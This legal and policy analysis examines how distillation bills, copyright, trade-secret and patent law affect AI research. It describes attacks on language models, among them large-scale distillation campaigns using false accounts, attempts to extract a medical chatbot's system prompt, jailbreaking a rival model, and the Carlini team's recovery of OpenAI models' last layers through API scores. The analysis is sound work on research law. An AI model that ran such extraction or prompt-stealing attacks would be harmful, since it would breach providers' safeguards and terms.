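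A more useful objection concerns how much the distillation helped. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of example answers used to train DeepSeek's R1 model, and says that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. If those were of average length, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax's share was much larger.

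CNAS admits that nobody outside the companies can measure the benefit. That would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. CNAS mainly argues that well-run companies in a competitive market would not put this much effort into distillation unless it helped them. That inference is reasonable, but it gives little indication of how much they gained. The figures for accounts and exchanges also come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

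### The case for new legislation

*Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) concludes that distillation is "not obviously illegal" under current US law. A paying customer can collect a model's answers without breaking into anything, copyright does not protect those answers, and the provider's terms do not bind someone who buys the answers from a middleman.

The closest precedent for treating the amount of data taken as wrongful in itself is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor copied 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that using a bot to collect more data than a person feasibly could might be an improper way to acquire a trade secret. Tiwari points out that a court would have to extend this reasoning to cover a customer who stayed within what the provider allowed.

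Supporters of legislation also argue that existing remedies do not reach the companies they worry about. Maldonado expects the reported campaigns violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but US prosecutors can rarely bring people in China to trial. Sanctions would at least put their employers' access to US technology and money at risk. She concedes that a state-backed laboratory might accept the sanctions and continue anyway.

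CNAS also argues that distillation is a security problem, because a developer can guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value through its API. US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese laboratories can buy, but distillation lets them generate training data on American servers instead. Chinese security agencies have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers. A distillation campaign can also spread its queries across OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so that each company sees only some of them. The companies are wary of sharing this information, partly because of antitrust law, but a government body could combine their reports.

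*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that slowing Chinese laboratories would give American ones more time to build safe models. This depends on American developers using the time for safety. Hansen also describes distillation as a process that uses false accounts. The campaigns Anthropic alleged involved false accounts, but the technique does not require them. A law that treats all distillation as fraudulent will also apply to people who used their own names.

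### What the White House and Congress have done

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). It says foreign entities, mainly in China, are running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. The administration commits to sharing information with American AI companies, developing defensive practices with them and exploring ways to hold those entities accountable. The memorandum also acknowledges that distillation has legitimate uses, including developing open-weight models.

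*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticises NSTM-4 for not specifying which legal powers the government would use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent partly answered this objection in July, when he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified US technology.

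The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would set up a procedure for using those powers. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. The government would have 180 days to assess which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks", and would then publish a list of attackers. Officials from several agencies would vote on whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, and the President could freeze any offender's property in the United States. The original bill assigned the assessment to the State Department, but the committee moved it to the Commerce Department.

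In June Huizenga tried to attach the whole bill to the annual defence bill. His text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), made the same transfer to Commerce and kept the definition of an attack. The attempt seems to have failed. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach a vote, and the only one it lists under Huizenga's name concerns missile technology for Australia and the UK. House Republicans (2026) announced on 23 July that the House had passed the defence bill.

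House and Senate negotiators were still settling the final version in early December. Maggie Eastland reported that congressional leaders had cleared three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment for inclusion, and she named no distillation bill among them. The negotiators had not published the text when she wrote, so it could still include a distillation provision.

Two other bills are at an earlier stage. The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act, S. 5252) has been with the Senate Banking Committee since Senator Bill Hagerty introduced it on 5 August. Its official title is almost identical to the House bill's, and the congressional record links it to the same sanctions statute. Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsor it, including the committee's chair, Tim Scott.

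The AI Cyber Defense Act takes a milder approach and contains no sanctions. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced it on 22 October, and it is before the House Science Committee. One of the two told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for stopping one. The definition could matter a great deal if companies or later laws adopted it. The bill limits eligible "stakeholders" to businesses that build, sell or support AI, so universities might be excluded from negotiating the definition.

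Congress appears to have passed none of the three bills as of 4 December 2026. Any bill still not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

### How H.R. 8283 defines an attack

A model extraction attack is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

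- it gets round technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaches terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

The purpose test depends on what the person intends to do with the answers, whatever their reasons. Under the definition, it does not matter whether the new model competes with the old one or whether anyone will release it. There is also no minimum number of queries.

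The condition about terms makes federal sanctions depend on a private contract. OpenAI prohibits using output to develop competing models, so a team that trains a research model with no commercial use can argue that it never broke the term. If another provider's ban were broader, the same study would be an attack under the bill. A company could therefore expand what the bill covers by editing its terms. The bill also does not require the term to be enforceable, so breaking a clause that a court would refuse to uphold might still count.

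The bill lets officials infer the purpose from the circumstances, including the volume, structure and timing of queries, concentration on particular capabilities, coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. These are sensible signs of a covert campaign, but they also describe a large benchmark. Evaluators send thousands of structured prompts about one ability, often in parallel, and a rival laboratory is most likely to do this shortly before it releases its own model.

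The exclusion protects training only if it complies with the owner's terms, falls within an exception the owner permits, or has the owner's express authorisation, so it gives researchers no permission beyond what the owner already allows.

The listing and sanctions provisions apply only to an "entity of concern". Most of that definition covers organisations in China, Russia and other countries that the government designates, or organisations under their control. But it also includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack on a US-owned closed model, so a university in an allied country can become an entity of concern through a single study.

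### A worked example: 50,000 answers in Paris

Suppose a research team at a university in Paris wants to know whether a US chatbot's tendency to flatter users passes to models trained on its answers. The team opens a paid account in its own name, collects 50,000 answers and trains a small open-weight model on them. The chatbot owner's terms prohibit using outputs to train any other model, and the team has not asked for permission. Because the small model and the chatbot have different base models, the team expects any transfer to come from flattery in the text rather than from hidden signals.

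The table applies H.R. 8283 to this team, to a US university that runs the same study, and to a Paris team that scores the 50,000 answers without training anything.

| Element | Paris, trains a model | US, trains a model | Paris, only evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with a US owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extracts "capabilities" | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |
| Purpose is to train or improve another model | Yes | Yes | No |
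| Breaches a specific no-training term | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exclusion for authorised training applies | No | No | Not needed |
| Foreign person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faces listing or sanctions | Yes | No | Only if officials infer a training purpose |

The Paris team's best textual argument is that flattery is a defect, not a capability. The bill does not define "capabilities", but its statement of findings uses the word to include weights, architectures and "other technical characteristics", which could cover a habit like flattery. Training on 50,000 competent answers would also improve the student's general skills, whether or not the team wanted that.

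The university might also invoke Article 7 of the EU copyright directive, which overrides contract terms that prevent research organisations from mining text and data. However, that rule applies to copyrighted works, and a chatbot's answers may not qualify. Even if a French court accepted the argument, its view of the contract would not bind the US Commerce Department.

If the Commerce Department identified the university as an attacker, the bill would require it to name the university on the public list. The government could also add the university to the Entity List, which could restrict its purchases of advanced US chips, or impose blocking sanctions, which would stop American cloud companies from serving it. Officials seem unlikely to take either of these optional steps against a French university over a paper about flattery. But the study's small size would be a weak defence, because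 Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek involved only three times as many exchanges.

The team could avoid the problem by getting the owner's written permission, which would bring the study within the exclusion, or by using an open-weight teacher, since the bill protects only closed models. An open-weight teacher would suit a general study of how traits transfer, but the team could not use it to learn whether this particular chatbot passes on its flattery.

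The US university does the same thing but faces no listing or sanctions, because it is not a foreign person. Its conduct still meets the definition of an attack, so it could be penalized under a later statute that used the same definition without limiting it to foreigners. It is still liable for breach of contract. If it ran the study jointly with the Paris team, the Paris team would carry the sanctions risk.

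The Paris evaluators are outside the definition because they are not training or improving a model. They could prove this by recording the study's purpose before they begin and keeping the answers out of any training set. A French AI company would have more difficulty if its safety team jailbroke an American model and used the results to strengthen the company's own model. Officials could say that the company bypassed a technical control to "improve another AI model". The company could reply that it extracted no capabilities and only learned where a rival's safeguards fail. The bill does not settle that dispute, but its rule on inferring purpose favours the officials.

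### The call for a research safe harbour

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports H.R. 8283 in principle, has proposed amendments that would resolve much of this. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado argues that federal sanctions should require deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities, not just a breach of a company's terms. She also asks for explicit safe harbours for academic research, legitimate security testing and open-source development, and for a public summary of the evidence for including each name on the list of attackers.

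The account-fraud requirement would help the Paris team more than the safe harbour would. Because the team used its own name, it would fall outside the definition without having to prove its work was academic. The French company's safety team would also benefit, even if it did not qualify as academic. The safe harbour would still matter to researchers who use invented customers to see what the public sees, since the bill treats a misrepresented credential as grounds for classifying their work as an attack.

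Supporters of the bill are reasonably wary of a broad academic exception. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers and patents, and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into industry. A company could ask a friendly university to collect and publish a rival model's answers, then train its product on them. Congress could address this by limiting the safe harbour to teams that keep the answers and the student model away from commercial developers, but that would make it harder for other scientists to check the results.

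IAPS wants to toughen the bill by treating every entity identified as an attacker as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft, which would help the government impose sanctions under a separate 2022 law. Its memo proposes a research exemption, but only from a ban on federal agencies using models made by entities of concern. If Congress adopted the trade-secret proposal and left the definition of an attack unchanged, the Paris university could face sanctions under a trade-secret statute for training a small model on answers it had paid for.

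## Copyright and trade-secret limits on looking inside a model

Copyright and trade-secret law already restrict the study of models, and the bills against distillation would add to those limits. Both laws affect researchers more if they want a model's weights or internal design than if they only ask it questions. Copyright is unusually hard to apply because no court in the US, the EU or the UK appears to have decided whether an AI developer owns a copyright in its model's weights.

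### Whether copyright protects weights

US copyright protects original works by human authors, but not a "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation", however original. Henderson and Lemley doubt that it covers model weights, because weights lack a human author, as discussed earlier, and are in effect the procedure by which a model turns a prompt into an answer.

Henderson and Lemley's argument against copyright in model weights is probably stronger than the argument for it, but a company with billions of dollars invested in a model has every reason to contest it. The company could compare its weights to machine code, which courts protect even though a compiler generates it automatically and almost nobody can read it. It could add that its staff chose the training data, the design of the network and the kinds of answer to reward. But machine code is translated from source code that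 a programmer wrote, and weights have no such human-written source. The staff who made those choices also could not have predicted a single number in the finished file. The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned similarly about outputs in January 2025, when it concluded that a prompt does not usually give its writer enough control over the result to make them its author.

EU law requires a work to reflect its author's free and creative choices, so copyright in weights is difficult to claim there too, for the same reason. A European developer might also cite the high cost of training to claim the database right, which protects a substantial investment in a collection of data and requires no creativity. But the items in a database must be independent of one another, and one weight means little without the rest. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004)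 that only money spent on finding, checking or presenting existing material counts, whereas training creates new numbers.

Developers have a somewhat better claim in the UK, where the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. The copyright lasts 50 years and belongs to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work, presumably the developer in the case of model weights. However, English courts now define originality by the author's creative choices, which a work with no author cannot contain. The government has consulted on abolishing the protection for computer-generated works.

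### Who owns a model's answers

The same arguments apply to outputs. In the United States, an answer that a model wrote without enough human contribution has no copyright. In the UK, the copyright might belong to whoever made the "arrangements" for the answer, but it is unclear whether that is the developer or the user. OpenAI and several other companies disclaim ownership anyway, so a researcher who quotes a chatbot's answers in a paper faces little risk from a copyright claim by the model's owner.

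The quoted answer may contain someone else's work, though, because models sometimes memorise their training data. In November 2025, two trial courts disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain copies of that data. The High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that a model that could reproduce song lyrics contained copies of them. On the Munich court's reasoning, a researcher who downloads a model that has memorised lyrics also copies the lyrics, and a licence from the model's developer would not cover that copying.

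### Fair use in the United States

If a court decided that copyright protects weights, a researcher who had copied or altered them outside the licence would rely on fair use. To judge fair use, courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

The most helpful precedent is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console, but Sega had not published what a cartridge needed to run on it. Accolade copied the code of several Sega games, translated it into readable form, worked out the requirements, and wrote its own games. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use because copying was the only way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect, and Accolade had a legitimate reason to want them. The court gave little weight to the copying of entire programs, since Accolade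 sold none of Sega's code. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the same court extended this reasoning to a direct competitor, whose software let people play PlayStation games without the console.

*Google v. Oracle* (2021) also favours researchers. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform so that programmers could write Android apps with commands they already knew. The Supreme Court assumed that copyright protected the lines and ruled 6–2 that copying them was fair use. It reasoned that the lines were bound up with functions and uncopyrightable ideas, which put them further from the core of copyright than most programs. That description fits model weights even better. But Google had taken only 0.4% of the relevant code, while a researcher usually has to copy the whole weights file.

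The most recent appeal ruling is less favourable. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted material was fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. ROSS was building a rival search engine, and its contractors used thousands of these headnotes to phrase the legal questions in about 25,000 training memos they wrote. The engine showed users only passages from judgments, which anyone may copy, and never the headnotes. The court still upheld the ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

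ROSS argued that its copying was like Accolade's because the headnotes never appeared in its product. The court rejected this argument, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, because it accepts copying at an intermediate stage only when that is necessary to reach unprotected material, such as code needed for compatibility. The court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," and ROSS could have written its questions from the judgments themselves.

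Safety researchers can use that sentence as a practical test. A team that wants to know whether Llama 4 has a hidden trigger has to copy Llama 4, but one studying how fine-tuning erodes refusals in general could use a model under an Apache licence instead. If the second team copies Llama 4 anyway, a court might decide that it did so for convenience.

The purpose of the study would probably help the researcher, though. ROSS made a substitute for Westlaw, and used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters did. Examining a model for flaws is a different purpose from selling its answers. The examination may drive away the owner's customers, but the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that copyright law protects against sales lost to a substitute, not sales lost because criticism put buyers off. A rival laboratory that used the copied weights to build its own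 chatbot would be in a position much more like ROSS's.

The ruling on market harm is more worrying for researchers. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* reports that the court found harm both to Westlaw's own market and to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. An AI company that sold research licences could argue by analogy that every unlicensed study cost it a fee. This argument is circular, because the company has a licence to sell only if the researcher needs permission. The analogy is also limited, because the court was considering a use that it found at most minimally transformative.

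Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The criticism matters for system prompts, which people write, often in short, plain sentences with little room for variation. If a headnote of that kind deserves copyright, a system prompt has a stronger claim to it.

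The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Delaware matters because many technology companies are incorporated there, and a plaintiff can generally sue a company where it is incorporated. The court distinguished ROSS's search engine from models that generate new text, so it did not decide whether training a language model is fair use. The case now goes back to the trial court for the remaining issues and damages.

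### The European right to observe and test a program

EU law gives people who study software a firmer but narrower right than fair use does. Article 5(3) of the 2009 Software Directive lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study or test how it works to find its underlying ideas and principles. They must do so while loading, running, displaying, transmitting or storing the program as they are entitled to. Article 8 voids any contract term to the contrary. UK law has kept both rules.

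*SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) shows how much a rival can do under EU copyright law. SAS sold statistical software with its own programming language. World Programming bought copies of a cheap edition for learners, whose licence allowed only "non-production" use. It studied how the software behaved and, without seeing the source code, wrote a competing product that ran the same scripts. The Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect a program's functions or its programming language, and that a licensee may study a program for a purpose the licence does not cover if it does not infringe the owner's exclusive rights. The English courts then rejected nearly all of SAS's claims.

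SAS also sued in North Carolina, where a jury awarded it $26.4 million, partly for breach of the same licence. The court tripled the award to $79.1 million under state law, and the Fourth Circuit upheld it in 2017. An English judge refused to enforce the judgment the following year, partly because the directive had made the licence terms void. A laboratory that relies on its European rights may therefore still be exposed if it has assets in the United States.

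It is unclear whether weights are a "computer program" because the directive does not define the term. Weights determine what the computer does, and the directive covers programs in any form. But they are also numbers that a separate, much shorter program uses in its calculations. In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a cheating tool for video games did not infringe copyright by changing the values of variables in a console's memory, because it did not change the game's code. A researcher could argue that fine-tuning also changes only values. The comparison is imperfect because the game created its variables as it ran, whereas a developer makes the weights beforehand and distributes them as the main part of its product.

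If weights count as a program, someone in the EU who lawfully downloads them can run the model and record what happens inside it while it answers, even if the licence forbids this. This permission covers much of interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. It does not cover fine-tuning, because the owner has a separate right to control changes to a program. A licence term against removing safety training could therefore be enforceable even if a term against studying the model was not.

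API users are in a weaker position because Article 5(3) protects a person with the right to use a copy, and the only copies are on the provider's servers. A user could argue that paying to run the program remotely gives them that right, but the provider performs most of the acts the directive lists, such as loading and storing. A user who only reads the answers copies no program and needs no copyright exception. However, if Article 5(3) does not cover them, they also cannot use Article 8 to void a ban on reverse engineering. The Court of Justice has not settled whether Article 5(3) covers API users. OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering applies except where the law overrides it, so European users have to work out whether their law does.

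Article 6 of the directive permits decompilation, which means turning machine code back into something like the source code. Decompiling must be indispensable for making an independently created program work with the original, and the person decompiling may not use the results for anything else or, in general, share them. The exception is therefore of limited help to safety researchers, because a study of whether a model deceives people has a different aim and a scientific paper makes its results public.

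### Data-mining exceptions in four jurisdictions

Exceptions for text and data mining may also cover the study of weights. The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines mining as automated analysis of text and data in digital form to generate information such as patterns and correlations. Searching a weights file for the numbers that cause a model to refuse a request fits that definition quite well.

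| Exception | Who can use it, and for what | Main conditions | Can a contract override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, for scientific research | Lawful access; secure storage of copies | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone, for any purpose | Lawful access; the owner has not reserved the right | Yes |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone, for non-commercial research only | Lawful access; acknowledgement where practicable; no passing on copies | No |
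| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone, for purposes other than enjoying what the work expresses | No more than necessary; no unreasonable harm to the owner | The Act has no rule on this |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone, including businesses, for computational data analysis | Lawful access; sharing copies only to verify results or for joint research | No |

Singapore's copyright law would suit a rival laboratory best. Section 244 of the Copyright Act covers commercial use, and the analysis it permits includes using a work as an example to improve a computer program. Under the Act's illustrations, a person who bypasses a paywall or breaches a database's terms of use does not have the lawful access that the section requires, but breaching terms that the Act makes void does not count.

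Japan's exception, Article 30-4, permits an even broader range of uses. It lets people use a work "in any way" when nobody is meant to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments the work expresses, and the Agency for Cultural Affairs says this includes reverse engineering software. However, Japanese lawyers disagree about whether a licence can prohibit these uses.

In the EU, the answer again depends on whether weights are a program. Article 4's exception covers rights in software, but Article 3's does not. If weights are a program, a university therefore has to use Article 4, and the developer can exclude mining by reserving its rights. If weights are some other kind of protected work, the university can use Article 3, which no contract can override, but it loses the right to observe and test.

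If copyright does not protect weights or answers, none of these exceptions applies, and a European researcher may be worse off. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had copied flight data in breach of Ryanair's terms. EU database law guarantees some rights to lawful users, but the Court of Justice held that those guarantees do not cover a database that the law does not protect, so Ryanair could restrict its use by contract. A chatbot's owner could make the same argument about unprotected answers. In the United States, where pre-emption might override such a contract, the lack of copyright tends to help the researcher.

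### Reverse engineering and trade secrets in the United States

Trade-secret law protects information whether or not a person wrote it, so it can cover model weights. It does not protect information the owner has published, so it does not cover the weights of Llama or gpt-oss, but it can still cover unpublished details of how Meta and OpenAI trained them.

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, "improper means" of acquiring a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The definition expressly excludes reverse engineering. A customer who buys API access, collects answers and calculates something about the model from them has a good argument that this is reverse engineering. The argument is weaker if the customer opened the account under a false name, because the secret's owner can call that a misrepresentation.

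The law is less clear when the terms of service prohibit reverse engineering. A promise not to reverse engineer a product is different from a promise to keep a secret, and in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012) a federal court in California held that breaking the first kind of promise did not by itself count as improper means under that state's trade-secret law. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* argues that someone who accepted the terms and then extracted outputs on a large scale is not an "arms-length reverse engineer", but acknowledges that the question is open. The ruling in *Compulife*, described earlier, would help the owner if the researcher used a bot to collect millions of answers.

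*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, a dispute over a medical chatbot's system prompt, might have settled some of this. OpenEvidence's complaint alleged "dozens" of attempts to trick the chatbot into revealing its instructions. Pathway replied in June 2025 that questioning a chatbot through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. A system prompt is also not obviously secret if the chatbot will reveal it to anyone who asks in the right way. After the defendants made that argument, OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint without its trade-secret and copyright claims, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*.

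No court ruled on the point. After another company, Doximity, bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, planning to pursue its allegations in a separate suit against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). That suit no longer includes trade-secret claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that a judge allowed claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed. Plaintiffs can drop claims for tactical reasons, so this is only modest evidence that prompting is lawful. It does suggest that how a researcher gets an account may matter more than the questions they ask.

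Trade-secret disputes between leading laboratories have so far concerned information that employees take with them when they change jobs. xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging former xAI employees to bring confidential information, including source code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case for a second time in June 2026, finding that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A safety team that hires from a rival could face a similar accusation even if it never prompts the rival's model.

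### Trade secrets in Europe and China

Article 3 of the EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive permits people to acquire a trade secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product. The product must be either publicly available or lawfully held by someone who is "free from any legally valid duty" to limit what they learn. A contract can therefore remove the protection, at least for a product that the researcher holds privately. The condition about duties applies only to privately held products, so a researcher could argue that no contract can restrict the study of a publicly available one. But the directive's preamble treats reverse engineering as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", and it is doubtful whether a service behind a login is a publicly available "product".

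Under the trade-secrets directive, a duty not to test a model counts only if it is valid. If Article 8 of the Software Directive makes a ban on testing void, the ban should not count as such a duty. The uncertainty about whether weights are a program, and whether an API user has a copy, therefore also affects trade-secret law. The UK did not include Article 3 of the trade-secrets directive in its trade-secret regulations, and English courts would fall back on the general law of confidence.

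China has moved closer to protecting model weights themselves. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, which had trained a model to turn users' faces into comic-book drawings. A rival camera app offered a very similar filter, and its model had nearly the same structure and parameters. The court relied on the general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, reasoning that Douyin had invested in designing and training the model and gained a competitive advantage from it. The rival had put the copied model into a product, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat someone who copies a model only to study it.

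A researcher who reveals a trade secret to disclose a safety problem may have a defence. US law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would often not cover a safety finding, because a model can be dangerous without being illegal. The EU directive is broader. It protects disclosures of misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity made to protect the general public interest, and they need not be made to officials.

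### Recovering part of OpenAI's models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these disputes by getting permission before conducting the best-known study of hidden parameters, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They worked out the width of five OpenAI models and, for two of them, recovered the entire last layer, the matrix that produces a score for every possible next word. They used the method described earlier, which works from many lists of these scores. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind, a direct competitor, and one from OpenAI.

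| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exact. The researchers chose not to recover the last layer of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure, so the costs for those models are estimates. They deleted the data from the attack afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they left the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models out of the paper. They published the other widths because OpenAI had already retired those models.

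The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 131 million parameters, or roughly 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go deeper. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that this limit comes from what a model's outputs can reveal about the layers beneath, and not just from the lack of a known method. A safety researcher would learn little about a model's behaviour from the last layer alone. The study by Carlini and colleagues was useful because it proved that APIs were exposing information their owners thought was private.

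The recovered layer also shows how poorly copyright fits weights. The method finds the matrix only up to an unknown transformation, so every number in the recovered version can differ from the original even though both perform the same function. Copyright protects a work's particular form, not its function, and in that sense the researchers had taken only the function.

A team that repeated the study without permission would have broken OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering or extraction, and its defence against a trade-secret claim would have depended on how a court treated that ban. If a team has permission and OpenAI confirms its figure for GPT-3.5 in confidence, the team has a clearer duty to keep the figure secret than an outsider who calculated it alone. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California independently discovered the same weakness and published an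 estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI does not appear to have sued them.

Before publishing their attack, Carlini and colleagues warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack relied on options that let customers see and adjust the scores of likely words. Other researchers used the same options to control what a model writes or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

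## Patents and the experimental-use exemption in different countries

Patent law can restrict researchers even if they have copied nothing and revealed no trade secrets. Most countries let people experiment on a patented invention without permission. In Germany and Japan, this exemption can protect even a rival company's safety team, but in the United States it protects almost nobody.

### When running a model could infringe a patent

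A patent's numbered claims define what its owner controls, and a person infringes a claim only by doing everything it describes. In July 2020 Google obtained a US patent on a version of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), claims computers that run such a network, storage media that hold the instructions for it, and the method of using it. All the claims involve self-attention, a calculation in which the network compares positions in a text to determine which are relevant to each other.

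Google has also patented a design closer to a modern chatbot. A database entry for one of its inventors, Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot*, lists six US patents on that design, issued between January 2023 and July 2025. An earlier application, Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues' *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (2020), claimed a method with three steps, repeated for every token:

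1. Join the prompt to the tokens the model has already written.
2. Run the result through a network with self-attention layers to score each possible next token.
3. Use the scores to choose the next token.

The claims that Google eventually obtained may be narrower. If these three steps were the whole claim, someone running Llama on their own hardware would carry out all of them whenever the model answered a question, and a licence from Meta would not cover Google's patents. Fine-tuning alone might leave out the last step, because the next token usually comes from the training example rather than the model. But the researcher then has to prompt the tuned model to find out what changed, which involves all three steps.

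A researcher who queries a closed model through an API is less likely to infringe a method claim, because the provider's computers perform most of the steps. In *Akamai v. Limelight* (2015), a US appeals court held that a person directly infringes a method claim only if they perform every step or are responsible for whoever performs the rest. System claims are riskier. *Centillion v. Qwest* (2011) held that customers can "use" a whole computer system, including the part on the provider's premises, if they put it to work and benefit from the result. An API customer arguably does both. The risk comes mainly from patents held by third parties, since a company that sells access to its own patented system authorises its customers to use it, at least within its terms.

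Patents also apply country by country. Google has a Canadian patent, issued in October 2023 according to the Government of Canada's *Patent 3144674 Summary*, from the same family as its 2020 US patent. The European Patent Office's *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2023) is a published application, which gives its owner no right to stop an experiment until the office grants the patent. Researchers therefore have to check which patents are in force where their computers are.

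A patent in force may still be invalidated if challenged. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), a US appeals court struck down patents that only applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. Google's claims describe the network itself, so they are harder to attack on that ground.

A patent owner would usually gain little by suing over a single experiment. US law guarantees a successful owner at least a reasonable royalty, but that royalty is small for running one model for a week, and the owner may never learn about an experiment on a private machine. An injunction is a more serious threat to a laboratory that tests models all year. The leading decisions on experimental use concern drugs, weedkillers, heart valves and laboratory equipment, so a court would have to apply them to AI by analogy.

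### Experimenting on an invention and experimenting with it

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, distinguishes research "on" an invention from research "with" it in its *Draft Reference Document on Research Exception* (2018). Research on an invention means working on the invention itself, for instance to improve it, while research with an invention means using it to work on something else. For example, testing whether a patented microscope magnifies as much as described in the patent is research on the microscope, while using it to look at bacteria is research with it.

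The reason for treating research on an invention differently from research that uses it as a tool is that inventors must publish how their inventions work in exchange for a patent. That disclosure would be worth much less if nobody could test the invention or build on it until the patent expired. But a biologist who uses a patented microscope in her research learns nothing about microscopes. She is the manufacturer's customer, and if she could use the microscope without paying, so could every other biologist.

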